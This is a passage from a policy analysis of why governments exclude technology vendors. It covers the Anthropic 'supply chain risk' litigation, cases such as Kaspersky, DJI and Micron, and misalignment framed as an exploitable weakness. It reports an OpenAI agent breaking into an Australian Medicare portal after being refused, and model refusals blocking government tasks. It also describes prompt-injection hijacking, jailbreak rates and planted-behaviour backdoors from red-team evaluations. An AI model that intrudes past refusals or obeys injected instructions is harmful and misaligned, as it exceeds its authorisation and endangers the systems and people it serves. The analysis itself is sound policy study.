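In the other case, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of their order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, and found that the balance favoured the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They did agree to decide the case quickly. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic under FASCSA, although Lin had stopped it from using the other statute two weeks earlier.

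The D.C. Circuit heard argument on 19 May, twice asked for further briefs, and upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September (No. 26-1049, 192 F.4th 537). Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

The majority's reading of FASCSA depends on two ordinary verbs in the statute, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.) Neither definition requires hostility or concealment. When Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a task, it controls how the product works, and the customer loses that function. On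 this reading, the company met the definition because of "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The court did not accept that the harsher words earlier in the list limit "manipulate" to bad actors. National Law Review reports that the verb appears in both of the definition's lists and does not always suggest bad intent.

The judges also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that there was a risk, according to MeriTalk. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure how the model would perform. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Officials could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might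 "fail to engage".

This is hard to reconcile with the undisputed evidence in California that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy. The two accounts conflict less if one distinguishes the model the Pentagon has already installed from the next one. Anthropic cannot access the installed model, but it could train the next one to refuse requests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority considered this sufficient even though the government had dropped its claim about deployed models.

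The evidence that Anthropic was *willing* to do this without telling the Pentagon is much weaker. The law firm notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and the California record contains no sign that the CDC suspected malice behind the refusals it encountered. But the majority did not need to find that Anthropic would act in secret, because on its reading an open restriction can also be a supply chain risk.

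### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, where both sides faced hard questions (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her dissent dealt only with the meaning of "supply chain risk". If she is right, the designation fails without the court having to decide the constitutional questions.

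She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the law's history, and came to the opposite conclusion. According to CCIA, she thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The statute's examples support her, since a supplier hides sabotage and malicious functions from its customer. An American company that builds safety restrictions into its product and tells the buyer about them is doing something quite different.

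Henderson also argued that the majority's "sterilized" definition deprives the word "risk" of its meaning. Suppose a contractor is willing and able to enforce its contract terms through the way its product works, and the Pentagon considers those terms unreasonably restrictive. On the majority's reading, the contractor is certain to manipulate the product, so officials would have no danger to assess and could establish a supply chain risk simply by objecting to the contract.

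As a result, she said, any other contractor that disagrees with the Secretary about terms must accept his demands "or risk being designated a national security threat under FASCSA". She could not believe that Congress intended this. Her argument is stronger because the Pentagon can already respond to terms it dislikes in the ordinary way, by buying from someone else.

The majority's best reply is that Congress chose "any person" for FASCSA instead of reusing "an adversary", so it evidently wanted the newer law to cover more people. But the broader phrase could do that by adding people such as criminals and disgruntled employees. It doesn't specify whether the person must intend harm.

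### Where the two courts contradict each other

The difference in wording explains only part of the split. The courts also disagreed on three matters where the statutes are the same or where the Constitution governs both cases:

| Matter | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why officials acted | To make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
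| Whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond | No, because nothing urgent justified skipping advance notice | Yes, because the Pentagon promptly gave notice and reasons, and let Anthropic contest the decision |
| Whether a milder measure would have been enough | The record showed no sign that the Pentagon had considered any | The Secretary's finding that none was available could stand |

The disagreement over motive is hard to settle because the events of late February support both courts' accounts. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract. On 24 February he demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay quiet, and he would presumably have dropped the threat if it had. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael listed the publicity among his reasons for calling the company a danger. Government lawyers also weakened the contract explanation when they told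 Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this to mean that signing would not have protected Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposes a rehearing, and by 18 November the court had not announced a decision. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing, and they seldom grant one. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

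For now, both rulings stand. Lin's order stops the government from enforcing the Section 3252 designation and agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, but the FASCSA exclusion still binds the Pentagon's suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement until a court or the Pentagon changes it. Civilian agencies may buy Claude for their own work, while the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it.

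### What the case does to the pattern

Anthropic's exclusion shows that officials can exclude a vendor based in the United States, and can do so quickly. DHS let Kaspersky contest its order for most of the 90 days before agencies had to start removing the company's products. Anthropic had three days to accept the Pentagon's terms and no advance notice of the case against it, and some civilian agencies cut it off within hours of Trump's post.

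However, the government did not base its exclusion of Anthropic on a finding that Claude was misaligned. Michael came closest to claiming misalignment when he warned of hidden biases and "drift", by which he meant that new data from Anthropic might degrade the model. Deployed models do not drift in that way, according to evidence that the government did not rebut. Hidden biases are a more serious possibility, but given the government's concession about "black box" models, they are no more a reason to exclude Anthropic than to exclude its competitors.

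Anthropic itself warned about what its model might get wrong, but the Pentagon still wanted the restriction on autonomous warfare removed. xAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused and got its model, Grok, onto classified systems despite warnings about Grok's safety.

Like DHS in the Kaspersky case, Michael asked what somebody could do with a product that the government depended on. But he feared the vendor's own leaders rather than a hostile state, and the harm he feared most was that the product would stop working or refuse to act. DHS could point to Russia's record of cyberattacks, whereas the Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation or planned to.

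The rest of the government did not treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer a newer model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA were already deploying it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were accurate, one part of the department was adopting Mythos while the others were under orders to remove Anthropic's products.

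## Four explanations of the difference, tested on hard cases

Nationality alone does not explain whom governments exclude. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, while American phone carriers replaced Huawei's equipment with equipment from Sweden and Finland. Four explanations go further than nationality, but comparing them requires cases where their predictions differ, and the best-known removals are not such cases. Kaspersky, for example, was subject to a hostile state, was largely beyond the reach of American courts, was cheap to replace and had few allies in Congress, so all four explanations predict its exclusion.

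### What each explanation predicts

The intent explanation is that security agencies exist to find enemies, so they do not treat a fault with no enemy behind it as a reason to exclude a vendor. If this is right, officials will exclude a vendor that a hostile state could direct even when nothing has gone wrong, but will respond to an accident with repairs, however serious it is. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts emergency measures. They applied the theory to environmental damage as well as military threats. An official could therefore present a software fault as a threat to survival, but would have to persuade people.

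That may be difficult. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013) that people judged a harm greater when it was intentional, even when the stated damage was identical. Their participants were not procurement officials, who have lawyers and written rules to correct their instincts.

According to the leverage explanation, governments rarely exclude domestic vendors because they have other ways to change those vendors' behaviour. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation: leaving it (exit) and pressing it to improve (voice). People who expect voice to work may put off leaving. A government has an unusually strong voice with a domestic firm because it can inspect, sue and compel it. For example, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher,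 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, asking a court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices. No American court could give the same orders to the Russian security services. The leverage explanation predicts that a government will exclude vendors sooner when it has less legal power over them, whether they are allied or hostile.

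According to the replacement explanation, agencies exclude the vendors they can do without. A vendor's nationality and the cause of a failure should matter little once officials have accounted for the cost of switching. Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner made a related argument in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011). They observed that the US government seldom debars large contractors over foreign bribery, and linked this to its dependence on them.

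The law and politics explanation is that domestic firms have constitutional rights, lobbyists and a place in industrial policy. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) is a standard economic model of the lobbying. In the model, politicians weigh general welfare against contributions from organised industries, which get more protection as a result. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade data in 1999 and found the predicted pattern, but they also found that politicians gave far more weight to welfare than to contributions.

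"Politics" can explain almost any decision after the fact. To be testable, the explanation has to predict that governments favour domestic firms over all foreign ones, including those from allied countries, and that they do so most where a domestic industry wants the business.

### Ericsson and Nokia: foreign and welcome

In July 2020 Britain told its carriers to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. BT, one of the largest, signed new contracts with Nokia and Ericsson within months. In the United States, Verizon gave Ericsson a contract worth $8.3 billion in 2021. The US attorney general, William Barr, had suggested in February 2020 that Americans, perhaps with allied partners, consider buying a controlling stake in Nokia, Ericsson or both.

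Neither Britain nor the United States excluded Ericsson from its networks, despite a major software failure and a bribery case. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for up to 32 million people on Britain's O2 network and disrupted SoftBank's service in Japan. A year later the company agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle American charges over bribery in several countries. It pleaded guilty in 2023 after prosecutors concluded that it had broken the terms of that settlement.

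The intent explanation fits well, since no attacker caused the outage and Sweden is not an adversary. The leverage explanation also fits, at least in the United States, because Ericsson's shares trade in New York and American prosecutors could fine the company and make it accept an outside monitor, much as they would with an American firm. This suggests measuring legal reach directly instead of inferring it from where a vendor has its headquarters.

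The replacement explanation predicts the same result, because a carrier that had ruled out Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia would have had few suppliers left apart from Samsung. The case hardly tests the explanations based on law and politics, because neither country had a large domestic maker of mobile base stations to protect, though the US government has subsidised more open network designs partly in the hope of creating one.

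Coming from a friendly country does not guarantee this treatment. American intelligence agencies excluded the Swiss company Acronis.

### Cranes and drones: Chinese and hard to replace

Port cranes are the hardest case for the intent explanation. In February 2024 the US Coast Guard said that nearly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports came from China. ZPMC, a state-owned manufacturer, made most of them. Operators can control and reprogram the cranes remotely, so a hostile state with the same access might be able to halt a port or track military cargo. Officials' argument against Huawei applied almost word for word to the cranes, but no good substitute was available. American factories had not made such cranes for about 30 years, and European and Japanese manufacturers charged more.

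The government left the installed Chinese cranes in place, and none of its measures set a date for removing them. President Biden issued an executive order that strengthened the Coast Guard's powers over port cybersecurity, and the Coast Guard directed crane owners to manage the risk. Coast Guard teams had checked 92 of more than 200 Chinese cranes by then. A 25% tariff on new Chinese cranes followed in September 2024. In late 2025 the Trump administration announced a 100% tariff and then suspended it as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

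Ports and private terminal operators own the cranes, so the government was not choosing equipment for its own systems. The same was true of the Huawei equipment that rural carriers owned, yet Congress paid them to remove it. Congress also restricted Pentagon contracts with companies that share data with LOGINK, a Chinese state platform for tracking cargo. LOGINK and the cranes raised similar worries about Chinese surveillance of shipping, but American ports could manage without LOGINK.

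Drones from DJI, a Chinese company, were also hard to replace. Estimates of its share of the American market mostly fall between 70% and 90%. The government did exclude them, but slowly:

- In August 2017 the Army told its units to stop using DJI products.
- In December 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones.
- In January 2020 the Interior Department grounded about 800 drones that were Chinese or had Chinese parts, with exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires.
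- In December 2023 Congress barred other federal agencies from buying Chinese drones, and gave them two years to stop flying the ones they had.
- In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale in the United States. Owners could keep flying older ones.

More than eight years therefore passed between the Army's order and a government-wide ban on use, which had some exceptions. By contrast, civilian agencies had removed most Kaspersky-branded products within three months of the DHS order. The replacement explanation predicts the slower pace but not the eventual ban, because American drones were still more expensive and harder to get. Skydio, the best-known American manufacturer, had to ration batteries in 2024 after China imposed sanctions on it.

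The last step looks more like industrial policy. The FCC's measure covered drones from allied countries as well as China, and in January 2026 the commission temporarily exempted drones that the Pentagon had vetted and those with enough American content. Concern about Chinese spying cannot explain a ban that initially covered every foreign manufacturer. Officials also said they worried about depending on imports during a war, which is a security reason, but one that also favours domestic firms.

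### China's treatment of American suppliers

China is a useful check because it views American companies much as Washington views Chinese ones. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, had failed a security review, so operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them. The regulator cited "relatively serious" security problems but published no technical evidence. Micron had earned about a tenth of its revenue in mainland China the year before.

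All four explanations predict China's ban on Micron. Beijing treats the United States as a rival, has limited power over a company based in Idaho, and could buy from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea or from its own chipmakers. The choice of Micron is more informative than the ban itself, because China depended more heavily on processors from Intel and Nvidia and restricted them more gradually. Purchasing guidelines from December 2023 steered government offices towards approved processors, all of them Chinese. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The replacement explanation fits this sequence well, since the restrictions widened as Chinese alternatives improved.

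China also removed a vendor from a friendly country. In 2014 its purchasing authorities dropped Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from the list of approved antivirus suppliers, which left five Chinese companies on it. This was a restriction rather than an exclusion. Favouring domestic industry explains the decision well, but intent explains it poorly because Russia was hardly an enemy of China.

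The Chinese government has punished its own technology companies but has not usually excluded them. In 2021 the industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a serious software flaw. Regulators stopped the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users, later fined it about $1.2 billion, and then let it register them again. The leverage explanation predicts this sequence of punishment, correction and return.

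None of the four explanations properly accounts for retaliation. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, while Finland did not ban the company by name. In a large Chinese 5G tender the following July, the share won by Sweden's Ericsson fell to about 2%, from 11% a year earlier, while Finland's Nokia went from nothing to about 4%. The two companies make similar equipment, and neither had become more dangerous to China. Many observers also saw the Micron decision as retaliation for American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. A government may sometimes exclude a vendor on security grounds in order to put pressure on another government.

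### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

European governments have to decide whether to exclude vendors from an ally that has become less predictable. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers about 15%. American law can require these American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive, whether he could guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had not happened.

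Washington might cut off access to a service as well as read the data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to move to openDesk, a German package of open-source office software.

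Several governments have made similar moves. Schleswig-Holstein, a German state, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft Office in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, France said its civil servants would use a French video-calling service instead of Teams and Zoom by 2027. The same month, its armed forces announced an agreement for AI models from Mistral, a French developer.

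These are mostly purchasing decisions and planned migrations, and they concern products with adequate substitutes. Moves away from American cloud services and the most capable AI models have been rarer. The German armed forces, for example, chose a version of Google's cloud that runs in their own data centres without an internet connection. This lets them keep the technology while giving Google and the US government much less access.

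The European Commission took a different approach to Chinese telecoms equipment, proposing a law in January 2026 that could force carriers across the European Union to remove equipment from "high-risk" suppliers. The proposal named no company, but Huawei and ZTE were the obvious candidates.

Intent explains the difference between the American and Chinese suppliers fairly well, and it also explains why European migration sped up when relations with Washington worsened. Similarly, Germany's interior ministry dropped the American carrier Verizon in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and moved the work to Deutsche Telekom. Replacement explains which products governments have left. Law and politics is harder to judge because European leaders openly want to build up domestic suppliers, but most agencies still buy from American ones.

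The evidence for the leverage explanation is mixed. Europe can and does fine American technology companies heavily, but it cannot stop Washington from giving those companies orders. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how a state with jurisdiction over the hubs of a global network can use them to gather information or cut others off. European governments have known about this risk for years, but most have kept their American suppliers.

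### Australia: two foreign AI developers, two responses

Australia provides the sharpest comparison because its government treated two foreign AI developers in opposite ways. In February 2025 it ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, although nobody had reported a break-in by a DeepSeek model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and none of the measures ministers announced afterwards excluded OpenAI.

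The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

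OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The non-public material included internal file names, and the portal normally gives researchers aggregated statistics. But the agent understood at some level that the portal was refusing it, or at least treated the refusals as obstacles. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

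OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for nine days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

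Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

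On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They promised a safety regulator that can impose large fines, and said developers would have to report serious incidents and let outside experts test their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Marles said the main lesson was that Australia had to work closely with the companies building the most advanced AI.

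The commitments are less firm than the announcement suggested. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour (CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*). But the recommendation was to "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027.

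The leverage explanation fits this case poorly. Australia had far less power over OpenAI than the United States has, and it depended on the company even to learn of the intrusion. The police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report. If governments exclude vendors they cannot control, Australia should have been more willing than the United States to exclude OpenAI, but both governments kept it. On 10 September, the date of the email to Services Australia, the US government announced a new agreement to supply ChatGPT to its agencies until the end of 2028 (FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

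Australia responded by trying to gain leverage through the new regulator and the reporting rules. This supports the weaker claim that governments prefer oversight to exclusion when they think a vendor will cooperate. DeepSeek was not offered oversight as an alternative to exclusion.

The difficulty of replacing OpenAI does not explain the result either. Its first contract with the Australian government, a one-year deal with the Treasury, was worth only $50,000, according to Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025). Officials had also approved Anthropic's products for ordinary official information (iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*). GovAI, the government's own AI service, offered models from Anthropic, Mistral and others alongside OpenAI's, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia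 and more*. These reports predate the disclosure, and use may have grown since, but an agency that lost OpenAI's models would still have had others.

OpenAI had no rights or standing as a domestic firm in Australia, but it did have something to offer because it is involved in building a huge data centre near Sydney (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). Ministers may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. That can only be part of the reason, because Canberra had already accepted such quarrels when it banned social media for children under 16 and imposed other rules on American platforms.

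That leaves intent as the explanation that best predicts both decisions. Officials worried about what the Chinese state might do through DeepSeek, and they accepted that OpenAI had not meant to break into anything. The cases also differ in other ways. DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China, whereas GovAI's chat service uses only models hosted in Australia, and Australian agencies were not using the agent that broke in. Even so, a government that judged vendors mainly by what their systems had done would have had more reason to exclude OpenAI.

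### How the explanations compare

In the table, "fits" means that the explanation predicts what the government did, and "no test" means that it makes no clear prediction.

| Case | What the government did | Intent | Leverage | Replacement | Law and politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson and Nokia in the US and Britain | Welcomed them | Fits | Fits in the US | Fits | No test: no large domestic rival |
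| Chinese port cranes in the US | Kept them, with security rules and tariffs | Fails | Fails | Fits | No test: no domestic manufacturer |
| DJI drones in the US | Excluded them over eight years | Fits | Fits | Fits the pace, not the outcome | Fits, especially the FCC's measure |
| Micron in China | Barred purchases for critical infrastructure | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| American software and cloud services in Europe | Kept most, replaced some office software | Mostly fits | Mixed | Fits | Mixed |
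| DeepSeek in Australia | Excluded it | Fits | Fits | Fits | No test: no domestic rival of that size |
| OpenAI in Australia | Kept it and planned new regulation | Fits | Fails | Fails | No test: OpenAI is foreign too |
| Anthropic in the US | The Pentagon excluded it | Fits only if refusing a contract term counts as hostility | Fails | Mixed | Rights fail, politics fits |

Of the four explanations, intent and replacement fit the hard cases best, especially when combined. Officials look for someone hostile who could use the product. If they find one, the cost of replacing the product largely determines how quickly and completely they remove it. This explains why Kaspersky was removed quickly, why DJI is being removed slowly and why the cranes remain at American ports. It also explains OpenAI's position in Australia, where the product was easy to replace but officials saw no one hostile who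 could use it.

The leverage explanation is less useful for explaining which vendors governments exclude than for predicting how they treat the ones they keep. Examples of such treatment include the fines for Ericsson, the suspension of Alibaba Cloud and Australia's planned regulator. Industrial policy clearly shaped the American drone ban and much of China's purchasing, but in most of the other cases its influence cannot be separated from that of security concerns.

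Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not a random sample. Hostility and lack of leverage also tend to go together, since a state that might attack through a vendor is unlikely to enforce another country's court orders against that vendor. The Australian comparison only partly separates the two. An Australian court could not easily compel either developer, but OpenAI did business in the country and had an allied government behind it.

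The exclusion of Acronis remains unexplained because the intelligence agencies gave no reason. Anthropic's is harder to explain, because the government had plenty of leverage over the company and relied on its model. The government did have a partial replacement, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic Labeled a Supply Chain Risk, Banned from Federal Government Contracts* (2026). But having a substitute only makes an exclusion easier, and doesn't explain why the government wanted to exclude Anthropic.

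The intent explanation could cover Anthropic if it were broadened slightly. Perhaps officials are alarmed by any outsider whose wishes might override theirs, whether a hostile state or a supplier's chief executive. That would cover both Kaspersky and Anthropic but not OpenAI's agents, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-ins. This version fits the evidence partly because it was based on the Anthropic case, so it needs testing on another case.

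### Whether the difference is justified

An official could defend the difference by arguing that enemies adapt. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that assessors cannot treat a terrorist attack like a random failure, because attackers choose targets in response to what defenders do. A Russian intelligence officer with access to federal computers could wait for a crisis and strike the systems that mattered most. An ordinary fault is not timed to do harm, and it tends to appear early, when someone can still repair it. On this view, a clean record is poor evidence that a hostile state's vendor is safe, but fairly good evidence that a domestic one is.

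The argument works well for expired certificates and less well for AI agents. The agent in Australia had no hostile purpose, but it did adapt to a defence. The fault also didn't come to light early, since OpenAI told the Australian government twelve weeks after the intrusion. Defenders of treating foreign and domestic vendors differently can reply that the agent was seeking health statistics, and that a foreign intelligence service would have wanted something more damaging. This is a fair point about the size of the harm in this case, but it would be risky to assume that every unintended goal will be as harmless.

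The other part of the defence is that exclusion is unnecessarily costly if a court can order a domestic company to change and an agency can inspect its work. This argument is stronger if governments use those powers and the repairs work. California has gone to court, but the White House accord is voluntary, and it is hard to confirm that a misaligned model has been repaired.

Critics who see a blind spot can point to the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, the day before the American ban on new Kaspersky sales took effect. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures and the Social Security Administration closed its offices to the public for the day. CrowdStrike's product had the same kind of privileged access as Kaspersky's. DHS had feared a harmful update from Kaspersky,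 but when CrowdStrike sent one by mistake, the US government did not exclude the company. Officials who judged danger only by a vendor's access and the damage it could do would have had reason to worry about both products.

The best reply is that excluding CrowdStrike would not have made anyone safer. The company withdrew the faulty file within hours and changed how it tests and releases updates, and any competing product could also fail. Excluding OpenAI raises the same problem, since an agency that switched to Anthropic or Meta might get a model with a similar fault.

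That is a good argument against excluding one developer for a weakness they all share, but it does not show that agencies should keep giving any of these models more access while nobody can confirm that the weakness has been fixed. Agencies could limit what an agent can reach, or withhold the riskiest tasks from every developer's models, without singling out a vendor. The defence is therefore a better reason to deal with vendors from hostile states first than to never exclude a domestic one. Neither the American nor the Australian response to OpenAI's break-ins specified how serious an unintended failure would have to be before an agency stopped using the company's models.

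## Whether misalignment can be described as a weakness an adversary could exploit

Officials are quicker to exclude a vendor when they can name someone hostile who might use its product. Anyone who thinks agencies take misalignment too lightly could therefore describe it in the same way, as a weakness in the model that Russia, China or a criminal gang might exploit. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

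- The model has a weakness in how it chooses what to do.
- An adversary can reach the weakness.
- An adversary who used it would harm the agency's mission.
- Testers can show that the weakness is there.

Unlike the argument against Kaspersky, this one does not depend on where the vendor has its headquarters or who can give it orders. It also does not depend on whether anyone put the weakness there on purpose, just as intent did not matter for the defects in Huawei's equipment. If all four premises hold for an American model, its developer's loyalty does not rebut the argument.

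The harm to the mission would depend mostly on how much access the agency gives the model, but also on the model's skills. The newest models are far better at breaking into computers than those of a few months earlier. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the start easier than AISI had intended, so the test doesn't show whether the models could break into a well-guarded agency. But a model with these skills could do serious damage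 if it used them on a target its user had not chosen.

### How much each failure needs an adversary

Alignment failures differ most in whether an adversary has to be involved at all:

| Failure | What happens | What an adversary has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An agent follows instructions hidden in the material it reads | Get that material in front of the agent |
| Jailbreaking | A user gets the model to do something it should refuse | Be the user, or get the user's access |
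| Planted behaviour | The model behaves normally until a situation that somebody chose in advance | Tamper with the model's training |
| Unintended aims | The model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted | Nothing |

Jailbreaking is not misalignment in the strict sense, since the user gets what the user wanted, but testers often measure it alongside hijacking.

The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon against Anthropic, sorts the dangers in much the same way. Its *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists poisoning, hijacking and "misbehaviors" as the major challenges for AI agents. It defines the first two as adversarial attacks and puts misbehaviors in a separate category.

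### Hijacking

An agent that sorts an official's email receives the official's instructions and the emails as one stream of text. Developers train models to obey the official and to treat the emails only as information, but the training is imperfect. If an email contains the right kind of instruction, the agent may carry it out, using whatever access the official has given it.

All four premises hold here. The weakness is in how the model determines whose instructions to follow, and anyone who can email the official may be able to reach it. The agent can then leak or damage whatever it has access to. Testers can measure the weakness by planting instructions in a simulated office and counting how often the agent follows them.

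The US government has already treated this weakness as a national security matter. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

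CAISI found a similar gap in jailbreaking. When testers used a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more for a chatbot that an agency opens to the public than for one that only its staff can use, because an adversary would first have to recruit an employee or steal an account to use the staff chatbot.

NIST's summary lists the security shortcomings of DeepSeek's models among the possible risks to national security, but it does not claim that DeepSeek or Beijing deliberately made the models obey attackers. A US government body has therefore presented a model's unintended behaviour as a national security finding without needing to show that the vendor meant harm. Most earlier bans on DeepSeek were based on where its app sent data.

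However, officials used the finding to warn against foreign AI in general. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking rates do not support such a broad claim, because they show only that some Chinese models were easier to hijack than some American ones and do not cover French or Japanese models. CAISI was also following President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models.

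A twelvefold gap also implies that some attacks on the American models succeeded. CAISI had earlier tested agents based on an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best at resisting hijacking on a standard set of attacks. The success rate rose sharply when CAISI's testers developed new attacks. A model's score can therefore depend as much on the testers' effort as on the model itself.

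CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger test, a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once. The success rate varied sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, and some worked across many models. An agency that changed supplier after a hijacking might therefore still be vulnerable to the same attack.

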